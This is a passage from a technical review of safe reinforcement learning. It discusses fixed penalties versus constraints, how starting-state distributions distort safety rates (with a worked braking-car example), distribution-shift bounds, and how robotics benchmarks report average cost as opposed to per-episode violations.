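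Fixed penalties are also poorly suited to a requirement that permits some failures. Massiani and colleagues describe a system that can wait, earning nothing, or take an action that earns a reward and then causes failure. The designer permits the action 10% of the time. The best policy always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two choices has the same return, and so does always taking the action. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that this problem extends beyond control. In some problems, no fixed penalty weight leads to the best solution within the limit.

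Training a neural network adds approximation errors. In the proofs, the values of safe and doomed states are independent, but changing a network to lower its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for neural network policies.

Thomas and colleagues have a second theorem for policies that plan with a learned model of the physics. The model must predict a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the policy must plan for the worst of them. In their experiments they averaged over several models instead, because planning for the worst case seemed to make exploration too cautious. The theorem therefore does not cover the policies they tested.

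Some popular algorithms also give a bonus for random actions. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that no finite penalty then makes the optimal policy completely safe, because every action keeps some probability. A large enough penalty can push the probability of each fatal action below any chosen δ, and the penalty needed grows with the bonus. If the chance of a fatal action were 0.1% per step, 39% of 500-step episodes would include one. Always taking the most likely action is safe once the penalty passes a finite threshold, so the same network could stay safe in 61% of episodes when its actions are sampled and in 100% when it always takes the most likely action.

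### Ending early and standing still

When rewards are negative, a policy can improve its return by failing sooner. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and an episode ends when the robot falls or after 500 steps. A robot that falls at step 20 scores −20, while one that stays upright scores −500. Falling therefore gives the higher return if the penalty for it is less than 480.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found this problem with an inverted pendulum. When the simulation gave negative rewards and stopped at failure, training could produce a policy that tipped the pendulum over, which prevented further negative rewards. Negative rewards are suitable, however, for tasks in which ending early is good. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) used them for a landing task, where the end of an episode generally means success.

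Positive rewards favor policies that prolong the episode, whether or not they do the task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested agents that learn a reward from demonstrations. Agents given only positive rewards always ran to the time limit and never learned the tasks. Agents given only negative rewards finished sooner, but in a task with several possible endings they succeeded less often than agents given neutral rewards.

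This bias can make a weak algorithm look good. On a balancing task, for example, it would look like skill at staying safe. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two tiny test tasks that differ only in whether every step earns +1 or −1. An algorithm biased towards long episodes does well when steps earn +1 and badly when they earn −1.

A policy can also avoid failure by doing very little. In their 2025 experiments, Massiani and colleagues trained a one-legged hopping robot with a penalty of 500 for unhealthy states such as falling. When the bonus for randomness was large, some policies hopped forward as intended, while others stood still and collected the reward for staying healthy. Thomas and colleagues removed the reward for staying healthy from their walking and hopping tasks, so the return measured mainly forward movement, and they counted violations separately.

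### Return and safety from the same episodes

Safe navigation policies often get almost no return, and other policies complete their task while breaking a safety limit. Readers can recognise both cases only if researchers report return and safety for the same episodes. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) reports the strict rate together with a "safe reward", the average return with every unsafe episode counted as zero.

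The table shows four of the eleven methods they compared on a task in which a small robot drives to goals among hazards:

| Method | Average return | Strict safety rate | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 15% | 0.95 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 47% | 1.3 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 68% | 1.6 |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 88% | −2.2 |

CUP had the highest return of all eleven methods, and C-TRPO had the highest strict rate. Wagner and colleagues averaged these numbers over the latest 50 episodes during training, when the policies were still exploring.

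Safe reward cannot replace the other two numbers. In the opening example, it ranks the fast policy (95) above the careful one (90), as plain return does, because the crashes already earned zero. When returns are negative, counting unsafe episodes as zero also raises the score. C-TRPO's score improved from −2.5 to −2.2 because its unsafe episodes had earned less than zero on average. Reporting the strict rate and separate average returns for safe and unsafe episodes would avoid both problems.

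### Penalties and constraints in experiments

A fixed penalty sets how much a violation lowers the return, whereas a constraint sets how much violation is allowed. The two are closely related in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Lagrangian relaxation, which adjusts the penalty weight λ during training, as often the most practical way to train a constrained policy.

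Fixed penalty weights can take many attempts to tune. Ramirez and colleagues describe a task in which at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable fixed weight took seven training runs, while a constrained method needed one. In a second task, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the fixed weights they tried hit the target, but the Lagrangian method did over a wide range of settings. Neither task involves control, and neither target corresponds to zero violations, the case in which the penalty theorems apply.

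The right weight also changes with the units of the cost. When *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reduced the cost of falling into a hole in a simulated task, it needed a larger weight to get similar results. Choosing a very large weight as a precaution has drawbacks, because large weights can make the training signal noisier and the policy too cautious (*CSPO*, 2026).

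In control tasks, fixed penalties have sometimes done better than adaptive ones. Tetteh and Fleming trained three policies for a simulated four-legged robot with fixed penalty weights. The average return was 2,656, and the worst 10% of episodes had an average cost of 0.9. The single run with an adaptive weight ended with a return of −628, and the average cost in its worst 10% of episodes was 6.1. They used fixed weights from then on, but they do not claim that fixed weights are better in general.

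Thomas and colleagues compared their penalty method with Lagrangian and other safe-learning methods on four simulated robots. Their method earned similar or higher returns with far fewer violations during training. It was also the only one of these safety methods that learned a model of the physics, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from the penalty.

Stating a constraint does not ensure that training will satisfy it. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two constrained methods earned better returns than the paper's own method on navigation tasks, but neither found a policy within the cost limit of 25. Wagner and colleagues explain that Lagrangian methods have particular trouble with a limit of zero because the cost can never be below it, so the weight on the cost can rise but never fall. The policy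 may stay unsafe if the weight starts too low, or too cautious if it starts too high. Raising the limit to 15 made the policies much less safe on the easier tasks without substantially improving their rewards.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) compared an adaptive penalty with a hard override that replaces an action when a model predicts that the next state will be unsafe. The final policies trained with the penalty had violation rates of 43% on a pendulum and 59% on a quadrotor drone. On the pendulum the standard deviation was 49 percentage points, so the result depended heavily on the training seed. The override had no violations by construction, but that guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model's predictions.

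### Whether a good reward is enough

Relying on the reward is easiest to justify when the requirement is no failures at all. A large enough penalty then expresses the requirement exactly, ordinary algorithms can optimise the penalised reward, and a return close to the maximum limits the failure rate. But calculating a large enough penalty requires a bound on the time to failure, which designers seldom know. Ramirez and colleagues also object that penalties make designers less accountable. Lowering a penalty weight weakens a requirement, as raising a stated limit does, but the change is less visible because it can pass for routine tuning.

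Brunke and colleagues define three levels of safety and place penalties at the lowest, where a method encourages a policy to satisfy constraints but doesn't guarantee that it will. They put limits on expected cost, the field's standard constraint, at the same level, so replacing a penalty with such a limit does not move a policy up a level. The experiments don't settle which of the two trains safer policies.

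For testing safety, a separate count of failures is clearly better than the return. The simulator already has to detect a failure before it can apply a penalty, so recording it takes almost no extra work, and the count doesn't depend on assumptions about the maximum reward or the discount.

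## Calculation and experiment: how the choice of starting states changes the result

### A car braking before a wall

The state of a braking car can be as simple as two numbers, so we can calculate a safety rate exactly. Suppose a car is driving at speed v straight at a wall x metres away. Each episode starts with a random speed between 0 and 10 m/s and a random distance between 0 and 10 m, both uniform and independent. The episode is safe if the car stops before the wall.

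The best possible controller brakes fully at once and stops the car in v²/10 metres. The learned policy brakes a little too gently and needs v²/8 metres. From 8 m/s, the best controller stops in 6.4 m and the policy in 8 m, so if the wall is 7 m away, only the policy hits it.

On a plot of distance against speed, the possible starts fill a square with an area of 100. The best controller fails from the starts below the curve x = v²/10, which cover an area of

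∫₀¹⁰ v²/10 dv = 33.3.

Its safety rate is therefore 66.7%. The policy fails below the higher curve, x = v²/8. This curve reaches the top of the square at 8.94 m/s, and above that speed the policy fails from every start. The area from which it fails is

∫₀^8.94 v²/8 dv + 10 × (10 − 8.94) = 29.8 + 10.6 = 40.4,

so its safety rate is 59.6%. That is 89.4% of the starts that the best controller can save.

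Other starting distributions give very different results for the same policy and the same brakes:

| Starting distribution | Policy | Best controller | Policy's share of savable starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the square | 59.6% | 66.7% | 89.4% |
| Below 4 m/s and more than 5 m away | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Between the two stopping curves | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Uniform, with distances up to 20 m | 79.2% | 83.3% | 95.0% |
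| Uniform in v² instead of v | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Within 1 m/s and 1 m of 7 m/s and 7 m | 73.8% | 98.7% | 74.8% |
| 95% from the second row, 5% from the first | 98.0% | 98.3% | 99.6% |

### Uniform, nominal and expected starts

Even with uniformly distributed starting states, the result depends on the limits chosen and on which variables are made uniform. Raising the maximum distance to 20 m adds mostly easy starts and lifts the policy's rate from 59.6% to 79.2%. Making v² (and so the car's kinetic energy) uniform instead of v makes fast starts more common and lowers the rate to 40%. Neither version is more correct than the other. Uniform starts are good for finding where a policy fails because they cover the whole range, but the overall percentage predicts real crashes only if real cars approach walls with the same distribution of distances and speeds.

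Many benchmarks instead start near one nominal state, as Gymnasium's cart and pole task does. The result depends on how much the starting states vary around it. Starting at exactly 7 m/s and 7 m from the wall, the car stops with 0.9 m to spare. It still always stops in time if the starting speed and distance vary by up to 0.2 m/s and 0.2 m, but it hits the wall in 26% of episodes if they vary by up to 1 m/s and 1 m.

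To predict accidents, the tests should use starts that reflect expected use, such as records of how fast and how close cars were when they had to brake. The last row of the table imitates such records, with 95% gentle starts and 5% from the whole square. All the failures come from the 5%. If the true share of these starts is 10%, the failure rate doubles from 2% to 4%, so the forecast depends on how well the records capture a small group of unusual starts. The records also depend on who was driving, since a more cautious driver would have slowed down earlier and had fewer emergencies.

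### Trained policies under several distributions

Robot-arm experiments show differences as large as the car's. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 50 fixed starts for each task. In one part of LIBERO, six of the ten tasks have the object to be picked up in the same place in all 50 starts. Across all ten tasks, the object's positions are within 4.8 mm of positions in the training demonstrations.

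Ide and colleagues moved the object by 4 to 12 cm and left the rest of the scene unchanged. On the standard starts, the models π0.5 and X-VLA succeeded 98.2% and 97.8% of the time. With the object moved, π0.5 succeeded 89.5% of the time, but X-VLA only 22.1%. In one task, X-VLA succeeded on every start before the object was moved and on none after it was moved 8 cm.

Further training can make a policy worse on the new starts without changing its score on the standard ones. After further training on one task, π0.5 still scored 100% on the standard starts, but its success rate with the object moved fell from 93.3% to 34.7%.

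These figures count completed tasks, and an arm that fails to pick up a can of soup may have done nothing unsafe. But a success rate, like a safety rate, is an average over starting states, so it also depends on their distribution.

In Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025), *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, failure is closer to a safety violation. A simulated agent must cross a narrow passage between two lava pits, and touching the lava ends the episode. One policy, trained only on recordings of an expert, did well from the task's usual starts but much worse from a second set of starts. Mehra and colleagues explain that a good policy stays near states the expert visited when it begins from the usual starts, but passes through states missing from the recordings when it begins from the second set.

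They changed the starts used in training, beginning episodes from states in the expert's recordings, especially states from which earlier episodes had ended quickly. The resulting policies did better from the second set of starts.

The choice of starting states can also reverse the ranking of two policies. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of a robot-arm policy on recordings of a person taking over after the policy had gone wrong. They then tested both policies from the middle of failures, such as a dropped object or a missed grasp. The copy completed the task 51.9% of the time and the original 22.2%. From normal starts, the copy succeeded 14.0% of the time and the original 43.9%.

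The copy had learned from slow human movements, and many of its attempts from normal starts ran out of time, so it had not simply forgotten the task. The two policies would tie on these averages if about half of all episodes began in the middle of a failure. This estimate is rough because the failures came from the three easiest of the benchmark's five difficulty levels, while the normal starts came from all five.

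### Starts close to the boundary

A policy can get a high safety rate just by starting far from danger. Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, warn about this and deliberately choose difficult starts. Their controllers must keep a vehicle inside a marked area, balance a pole on a cart, and keep a car in its lane using a camera, all with inaccurate information about the state.

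The "unsafe ratio" is the fraction of 10-second runs that leave the safe set. Every run begins from a critical start, a state from which the system would leave the safe set within one second if the control input were zero. Controllers that treated the inaccurate information as correct had unsafe ratios of 0.58, 0.85 and 0.61 on the three tasks. Controllers trained to allow for the errors had lower ratios.

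For the car and the wall, the critical starts are those with x below v, because a car that doesn't brake covers v metres in one second. They make up half the square. The policy is safe from 21.3% of them and from 97.9% of the other half. Its unsafe ratio on the critical starts is therefore 0.787, most of which is unavoidable, since even the best controller has a ratio of 0.667.

The rule that Sun and colleagues use doesn't check whether any controller could have stayed safe from a given start, so some of the failures they counted may have been unavoidable. Comparing controllers from the same starts shows the most that could have been. If one controller has an unsafe ratio of 0.1, failure can be unavoidable from at most 10% of those starts.

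### Leaving out starts that no controller can save

In the car example with uniform starts, 59.6% of episodes are safe. Another 7% end in a crash that a better controller would have prevented, and the remaining 33% end in a crash that no controller could prevent. The overall safe rate is the one to use for predicting crashes. The safe rate among starts from which a crash is avoidable (those inside the viability kernel) is 89.4%, which is more useful for judging the controller.

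The starting distribution still affects the result after dividing by the savable starts. In the table above, the share of savable starts that the policy keeps safe ranges from 0% to 100%.

The denominator is also hard to calculate for most systems. In *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) calculated the savable states of a simple simulated robot with a numerical method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. This method is practical only when the state consists of a few numbers.

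Ma and colleagues' method, FAC-SIS, trains a policy together with a function that scores how dangerous each state is. A state is infeasible if no action lowers its score as required. They tried three starting distributions, varying the positions of the robot and an obstacle, and found that hardly any of the states they sampled were infeasible. This supports the danger function, but it is not a comparison of safety rates. The three distributions are also similar, since the robot always starts a short distance from the obstacle and faces roughly towards the goal.

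In a separate test of 100 runs, the robot never entered the obstacle, but one run reached an infeasible state. Ma and colleagues suggest that the test states may have differed from the training states, but one run is too few to confirm this.

When nobody can calculate which starts are savable, another controller can help identify them. In a deterministic system, a start is savable if any controller succeeds from it. Ide and colleagues applied this idea to their robot arms by trying 50 combinations of task and object position and keeping the 27 on which another model, VLA-JEPA, succeeded at least 75% of the time. Impossible tasks therefore can't explain X-VLA's poor results.

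A weak reference controller makes this kind of test too easy. If the reference for the braking car needed v²/7 metres to stop, it would select only starts from which the policy also stops, and the policy would score 100%. Ide and colleagues checked for this problem by selecting positions with other models and thresholds. In 90 of 92 comparisons between two models, the model that was ahead stayed ahead.

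### Invalid starts and badly designed scenarios

Some simulated starts are impossible in a different sense, because they could not occur in reality. A simulator may start an episode with two objects overlapping and then throw them apart. Li and colleagues generated 500 normal starts from random seeds and ran a validity check that did not depend on any policy. They fixed the check before testing policies from these starts. Of the 500 starts, 437 passed, and they used 437 as the denominator for every policy.

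This procedure is sound because nobody could drop a start after seeing a favoured policy fail from it. The check also removed similar numbers at each difficulty level, between 12 and 15 out of 100. But the exclusions do affect the success rate. The original policy completed 192 of the 437 remaining tasks, or 43.9%, and would have scored 38.4% if the 63 invalid starts had counted as failures.

Another 58 of the original policy's 437 runs ended in a physics fault, and Li and colleagues counted these as failures. Leaving them out would have raised the rate to 50.7%, but would have been harder to justify, because a fault in the middle of a run can depend on what the arm did. A policy that pushes objects violently might cause more faults, and removing them would then inflate its rate.

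Excluding an invalid start is easier to defend than excluding one from which no controller can stay safe. A real car can be heading for a wall 5 m away at 9 m/s. No controller can stop it in time, but the crash may still be the designers' fault, for example because they set the speed limit too high or because the sensor detects walls too late. A test that excludes such starts will not show these problems.

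For the braking car, a perfect policy would raise the raw rate only from 59.6% to 66.7%. Limiting the speed to 5 m/s, with starting speeds uniform up to that limit, would raise it to 89.6% with the same policy. Someone who saw only the 89.4% rate among savable starts would probably try to improve the controller, although limiting the speed would prevent far more crashes.

Researchers who exclude starts should therefore report how many they excluded and why, along with the raw rate. They should also keep simulator errors separate from starts that are possible but hopeless. If most of a test's starts are hopeless, either the test is badly designed or the machine is unsafe to use in those conditions, and readers need to know which.

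### The average start and the worst start

An average can hide a group of starts from which the policy nearly always fails. With uniform starts, the braking policy stays safe on 98.3% of starts below 2 m/s but only 4.8% of those between 8 and 10 m/s. The best controller stays safe on 18.7% of these faster starts, so the policy saves only about a quarter of those that can be saved, compared with 89.4% across all speeds. In *FailPoint-X*, the original policy's success rate also falls with difficulty, from 77.3% at the easiest level to 19.3% at the hardest.

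The strictest alternative to the average is the lowest safety probability from any single start. This matters when different people face different starts. Suppose a company installs 100 robots, each of which always starts from its own loading dock. At 99 docks, a run is safe with probability 99.9%, and at the last dock with probability 50%. The average is 99.4%, which may satisfy the company, but people at the last dock face an unsafe run about half the time.

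In a deterministic system, the worst-start rate is usually too crude for comparing policies, because a single failing start reduces it to zero. The braking policy scores zero even if the test includes only savable starts. A much better policy that needed v²/9.9 metres to stop would also score zero, because it would fail from a few starts that the best controller saves.

For such systems, finding a set of starts that are all safe is more useful. The braking policy is safe whenever x is greater than v²/8, so a designer could require it to take over while that condition still holds. Random testing can miss a small failing region inside such a set, so guaranteeing safety from every start requires a proof.

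### How far the rate can move

Suppose a policy was tested with starting distribution ρ, and users will run it with a different distribution, ρ′. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of starts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If f(s) is the probability of a safe episode from start s, then

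|Σ ρ′(s) f(s) − Σ ρ(s) f(s)| ≤ TV.

This holds because changing ρ into ρ′ moves a total probability of TV from some starting states to others. Since f lies between 0 and 1, this can change the average of f by at most TV.

For the car, the mixture in the last row of the table takes 95% of its starts from the gentle starts in the second row and 5% from the whole square. One fifth of the square is gentle, so only 4% of the mixture's starts are not gentle. A policy with a rate of 100% on the gentle starts must therefore have a rate of at least 96% on the mixture. The actual rate is 98.0%.

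The bound is less helpful when failures are rare. If a policy fails in 0.1% of episodes under ρ, a total variation distance of 5% would allow a failure rate of 5.1% under ρ′, which is 51 times as high.

A second bound uses the ratio between the two distributions. If no start becomes more than κ times as likely, so that ρ′(s) ≤ κρ(s) for every s, then

failure rate under ρ′ ≤ κ × failure rate under ρ.

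This holds because no start's contribution to the failure rate can grow more than κ-fold. With κ = 50, a failure rate of 0.1% can become 5% if every start that leads to failure becomes 50 times as likely. The total variation distance between the two distributions can then be as small as 4.9%, so they may look much alike in ordinary records. With κ = 2, the failure rate can't exceed 0.2%, even though up to half of the probability may have moved to other starts.

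The second bound gives no guarantee if ρ′ includes starts that could never occur under ρ. For example, the braking policy never fails on gentle starts, but its failure rate on the whole square is 40.4%. If a small fraction ε of the new starts lies outside the tested range, the failure rate is at most ε plus κ times the old rate. In the example with κ = 50, the limit would be 7% if 2% of the new starts were outside that range.

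Both bounds cover only a change in the starting states. A wet road lengthens the stopping distance and changes f itself, so a policy could become much less safe from the same starts. The bounds also apply to the true failure rate, which a finite test can only estimate. Using them requires knowing how common the dangerous starts will be, which is often the least certain part of ρ′. Testers who know both distributions can deliberately sample dangerous starts more often and reweight the results to correct for this.

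### Average-cost limits under new starts

An expected-cost constraint is just as sensitive to the starting distribution, because the average cost is also a weighted average over starts. If an episode's cost can range from 0 to 1,000, moving 2.5% of the probability to different starting states can raise the average by 25, which is the entire cost limit in many benchmarks.

Tercan and Ozay studied this in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), using a simulated pendulum mounted at the surface of a pool. The controller has to swing the pendulum upright and hold it there, while keeping the average time under water and the average energy used by the motor within set limits. They calculated the best policy for each of three starting distributions: mostly upright, mostly hanging down, and uniform.

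The policy for upright starts broke the energy limit under most other distributions. A pendulum that starts near the top needs little force, so the policy could use a lot of force from the other, rarer starting states and still keep its average energy within the limit. When those states became common, the average exceeded the limit. The policies for hanging and uniform starts met the limits under more distributions, but they sometimes used less force than they could have.

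Tercan and Ozay then generated 100 random starting distributions. They counted those under which each policy met both limits and had a return within 0.01 of the best achievable:

| Starts the policy was optimised for | Share of distributions passed |
|---|---|
| Mostly upright | 33% |
| Mostly hanging down | 1% |
| Uniform | 51% |

The hanging-start policy scored 1% because it was more cautious than necessary and so lost too much return, not because it usually broke the limits. An engineer who cares mainly about the limits might still prefer it to the upright-start policy.

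Without constraints, a single policy can be optimal from every start, so its designer doesn't need to know the starting distribution. An average-cost limit makes that distribution matter, because a policy can offset high costs from some starts with low costs from others, as in Sootla and colleagues' double-pendulum task. A statewise limit on the average cost avoids this dependence, since a policy that meets the limit from every start also meets it for any mixture of them.

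If a policy's average cost from each start is known, it is easy to check whether the policy meets an average-cost limit under a new distribution of starts. The new average is the sum of these costs weighted by ρ′. To find out whether another policy would now earn a higher return, one normally has to solve the problem again. Tercan and Ozay avoid this by using the original solution to calculate an upper limit on the achievable return. For their 100 distributions, this check took 0.03 seconds instead of about 16 minutes. It is slightly too strict. The upright-start policy passed under 26% of the distributions instead of 33%, but the figures for the other two policies did not change.

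### Fixed lists, fresh draws and training starts

Testers can use the same list of starts every time, as LIBERO does with its 50 per task, or draw new ones for each test. A fixed list is good for comparing policies because none of them gets an easier set of starts by luck. *FailPoint-X* uses fixed lists for both its normal starts and its failure states.

A fixed list of starting states tests a policy only from those states. Running a deterministic policy ten times from each of 50 fixed starts in a deterministic simulator gives at most 50 different results, not 500. Developers who repeatedly choose the version with the best score may also end up with a policy that suits those particular starts.

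Fresh draws avoid both problems. Testers can make them repeatable by publishing the random seeds afterwards, and can run every policy on the same new draws, which keeps the main advantage of a fixed list. Fresh draws are better for estimating a safety rate, but a fixed list is still useful for checking whether a software update has broken anything.

Drawing new starting states does not help if the distribution is too narrow. Researchers often train and test a policy with the same simulator settings. This gives a fair estimate for those settings, which is enough if the policy will be used in the same conditions. But even a million new starts within 5 mm of the training positions would not have revealed what happened to X-VLA when the object moved by 8 cm.

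Testers should therefore test a policy on both the training distribution and a wider one, with other positions and speeds or more hazards. If the policy does worse on the wider one, they still have to find out whether any policy could have stayed safe from the starts where it failed.

When the state has only a few important variables, researchers can also publish results for separate groups of starting states, so that readers can calculate a rate for their own use. Suppose a reader's cars approach walls at 0–2 m/s in 90% of cases and at 8–10 m/s in the other 10%. The braking policy's rates for those two groups are 98.3% and 4.8%, so the expected rate is 0.9 × 98.3% + 0.1 × 4.8% = 89.0%. This assumes that speeds and distances within each group are distributed as they were in the test. If the reader's fast cars always start at least 13 m from the wall, for example, the policy stops all of them.

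## Benchmark experiments: average cost compared with episode-by-episode results

Simulation benchmarks start each episode from a new random state and record the episode's cost, so they already collect the data needed to count safe episodes. Published results usually include only the average cost, which can be within the limit even when many episodes exceed it.

### How the main suites score safety

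In OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (Ray and colleagues, 2019), simulated robots drive to goals, push boxes or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The benchmark randomises the layout so that a policy can't succeed by memorising one route. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) moved these tasks to a newer physics engine and added more robots and tasks, including walking robots with a speed limit.

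*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) simulates a cart and pole and two simplified drones, so that engineers can compare learned policies with traditional controllers. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) adds robot arms and hazards that chase the robot. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) runs similar tasks on graphics processors, at 25 to 180 times the top speed of Safety-Gymnasium.

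| Suite | Random elements | Main safety numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Layout of goals, hazards and other objects | Average episode cost; average cost per step over training |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Layout of objects; new goals during the episode | Average episode cost |
| safe-control-gym | Starting state; masses and lengths; disturbances | Fraction of time in violation |
| GUARD | New goals during the episode | Average cost and cost rate, often relative to an unconstrained policy |
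| CRAX | Positions of hazards and targets | Average episode cost; share of tasks within budget; average overshoot in training |

Safety-Gymnasium tests often use episodes of up to 1,000 steps with a budget of 25. None of the numbers in the table is a strict rate or a within-budget rate, although some look similar.

Tomilin and colleagues report a "Safe%" of 96 for PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm with an adaptive penalty weight. This means that its average cost was below the budget of 25 on 23 of 24 combinations of task and difficulty level, not that 96% of episodes were safe. Ordinary PPO, which ignores costs, also counts as safe on two of the eight easiest tasks, so the budget on such tasks is too generous to show whether a method has learned to be safe.

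Yuan and colleagues require their constraints to hold at every step, but they report the fraction of time a controller spends violating them. If that fraction is 1% and each run has 500 steps, the average run has five unsafe steps. The strict rate, meaning the share of runs with no violations, could be anywhere from 0%, if every run has a few unsafe steps, to 99%, if one run in a hundred is unsafe throughout.

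Zhao and colleagues set the cost limit to zero in training. This is the only limit at which the expected-cost constraint and the strict rate agree, because non-negative costs average zero only if every episode has zero cost. Several standard methods had trouble reaching zero violations. The results do not show how many of their episodes had no violations.

Zhao and colleagues also divide each method's cost by the cost of TRPO, an algorithm that only maximises return. They conclude that safe-learning methods cope well with hazards that chase the robot, because most of these ratios fell when such hazards replaced static ones. But TRPO's cost rose. If a method's cost rises from 10 to 15 while TRPO's rises from 20 to 50, its ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.3 even though the method has become less safe.

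### Dangerous episodes behind an acceptable average

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) was among the earlier papers to count the episodes whose cost exceeded a limit. It objects to average-cost limits because low costs from some starting states can offset high costs from others, and because the average doesn't show which states are unsafe.

The FAC method gives each state its own penalty weight, which a second neural network calculates. The weight rises while the expected cost from that state is above the limit. If no policy can meet the limit from a state, its weight should in theory rise forever, so a very large weight suggests such a state.

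Ma and colleagues tested FAC on two Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 10% unsafe steps. They called an episode dangerous if it exceeded this limit, and ran 100 test episodes per method on each task. FAC had 3 dangerous episodes on the button task and 8 on the goal task. The three methods that limit only the average had between 47 and 77.

PPO-Lagrangian on the goal task shows the problem with averages most clearly. At the end of training, 9.8% of its steps were unsafe on average, just within the limit, but 47 of the 100 test episodes were dangerous.

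The results are weaker evidence that the separate penalty weights made FAC safer. FAC averaged only 6.1% to 6.4% unsafe steps, so it may have had fewer dangerous episodes because it was more cautious overall. It also earned lower returns than the other methods on both tasks. A fairer test would have trained PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of about 6%.

In GUARD, Zhao and colleagues compared separate weights with a single weight, using the same algorithm. Separate weights gave higher returns but also higher costs, especially for a swimming robot and a four-legged one. This casts some doubt on FAC's advantage, but the comparison used average costs, so it did not test whether FAC reduces the number of dangerous episodes.

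FAC's definition of danger is also lenient. It would allow 100 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode, four times the usual budget of 25. The three dangerous episodes on the button task are therefore weak evidence about FAC's strict rate.

Ma and colleagues also claim a theoretical advantage in the return a policy earns. They prove, under convexity assumptions, that the best policy under their constraint earns at least as much as the best policy under an average limit. But another of their theorems implies that, if every start can be made safe, every policy that meets their constraint also meets the average limit, so the best policy under their constraint can at most earn the same return.

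### The worst tenth of episodes in navigation

Tetteh and Fleming measured how far the worst episodes go over budget. They tested five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, though not every algorithm on every task. Three of the algorithms were Lagrangian methods. The other two, CPO and FOCOPS, limit each policy update according to its estimated effect on average cost.

They ran each final policy for 100 episodes without random actions, using the same 100 random seeds to set the layouts so that no policy got easier layouts by luck. They then averaged each policy's ten highest episode costs, which estimates the CVaR for the worst 10%. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

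| Algorithm | Task | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst 10% | Other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 58 |
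| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 49 |

The worst-10% costs are 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget of 25. But the mean cost is also over budget in eight of the nine rows, so the mean alone is enough to show that those policies failed. In seven rows, even the other 90% of episodes have an average cost above 25.

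CPO on PointGoal1 is the exception. Its mean cost of 19 is within budget, but its worst 10% of episodes had a mean cost of 139 and account for almost three quarters of the total. It had these severe failures while barely doing the task, with a return of only 2.9 compared with about 25 for the best methods. These numbers are averages over three training runs, so they don't show whether each run met the budget.

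A second experiment included PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box to a goal. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a worst-10% cost of 76. Tetteh and Fleming's method, OQ-SAC, had a mean cost of 20 and a worst-10% cost of 204. Both methods had returns of about zero. In these navigation experiments, the methods whose mean cost was within budget made little or no progress on the task.

Tetteh and Fleming also tried four types of stricter constraint on PointGoal1. One adds the remaining budget to the state, as Sootla and colleagues do, and another penalises actions with a high predicted worst-case cost. None of the policies they measured brought the worst-10% cost within budget. As the penalties grew, returns fell towards zero while the worst-10% cost stayed above about 130.

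This doesn't prove that the task can't be done safely. If the robot starts outside the hazards and they don't move, a policy that stands still has no cost. Training didn't produce even that policy, so the learning algorithms may be the problem.

### Why the walking robots did better

Safe episodes with high returns were common in locomotion, where a simulated legged robot must move forward without breaking a speed limit. OQ-SAC combines a penalty on predicted worst-case costs with a more optimistic way of exploring. It kept the worst-10% cost within budget in every training run on three of the four locomotion tasks. On the fourth, Walker2d, it did so in four of five runs, and the other run was slightly over budget at 28.3. On the four navigation tasks, its worst-10% costs averaged between 204 and 468.

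The success did not depend on OQ-SAC's special features. On two tasks, the policies stayed within budget when Tetteh and Fleming removed either the worst-case penalty or the optimistic exploration. They also trained SAC-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah with an average limit of 10 instead of 25. Its worst-10% cost was zero, but its return was 1,693, compared with 2,868 for OQ-SAC. This was a single run, but it shows that a stricter average limit can be enough to control the worst episodes.

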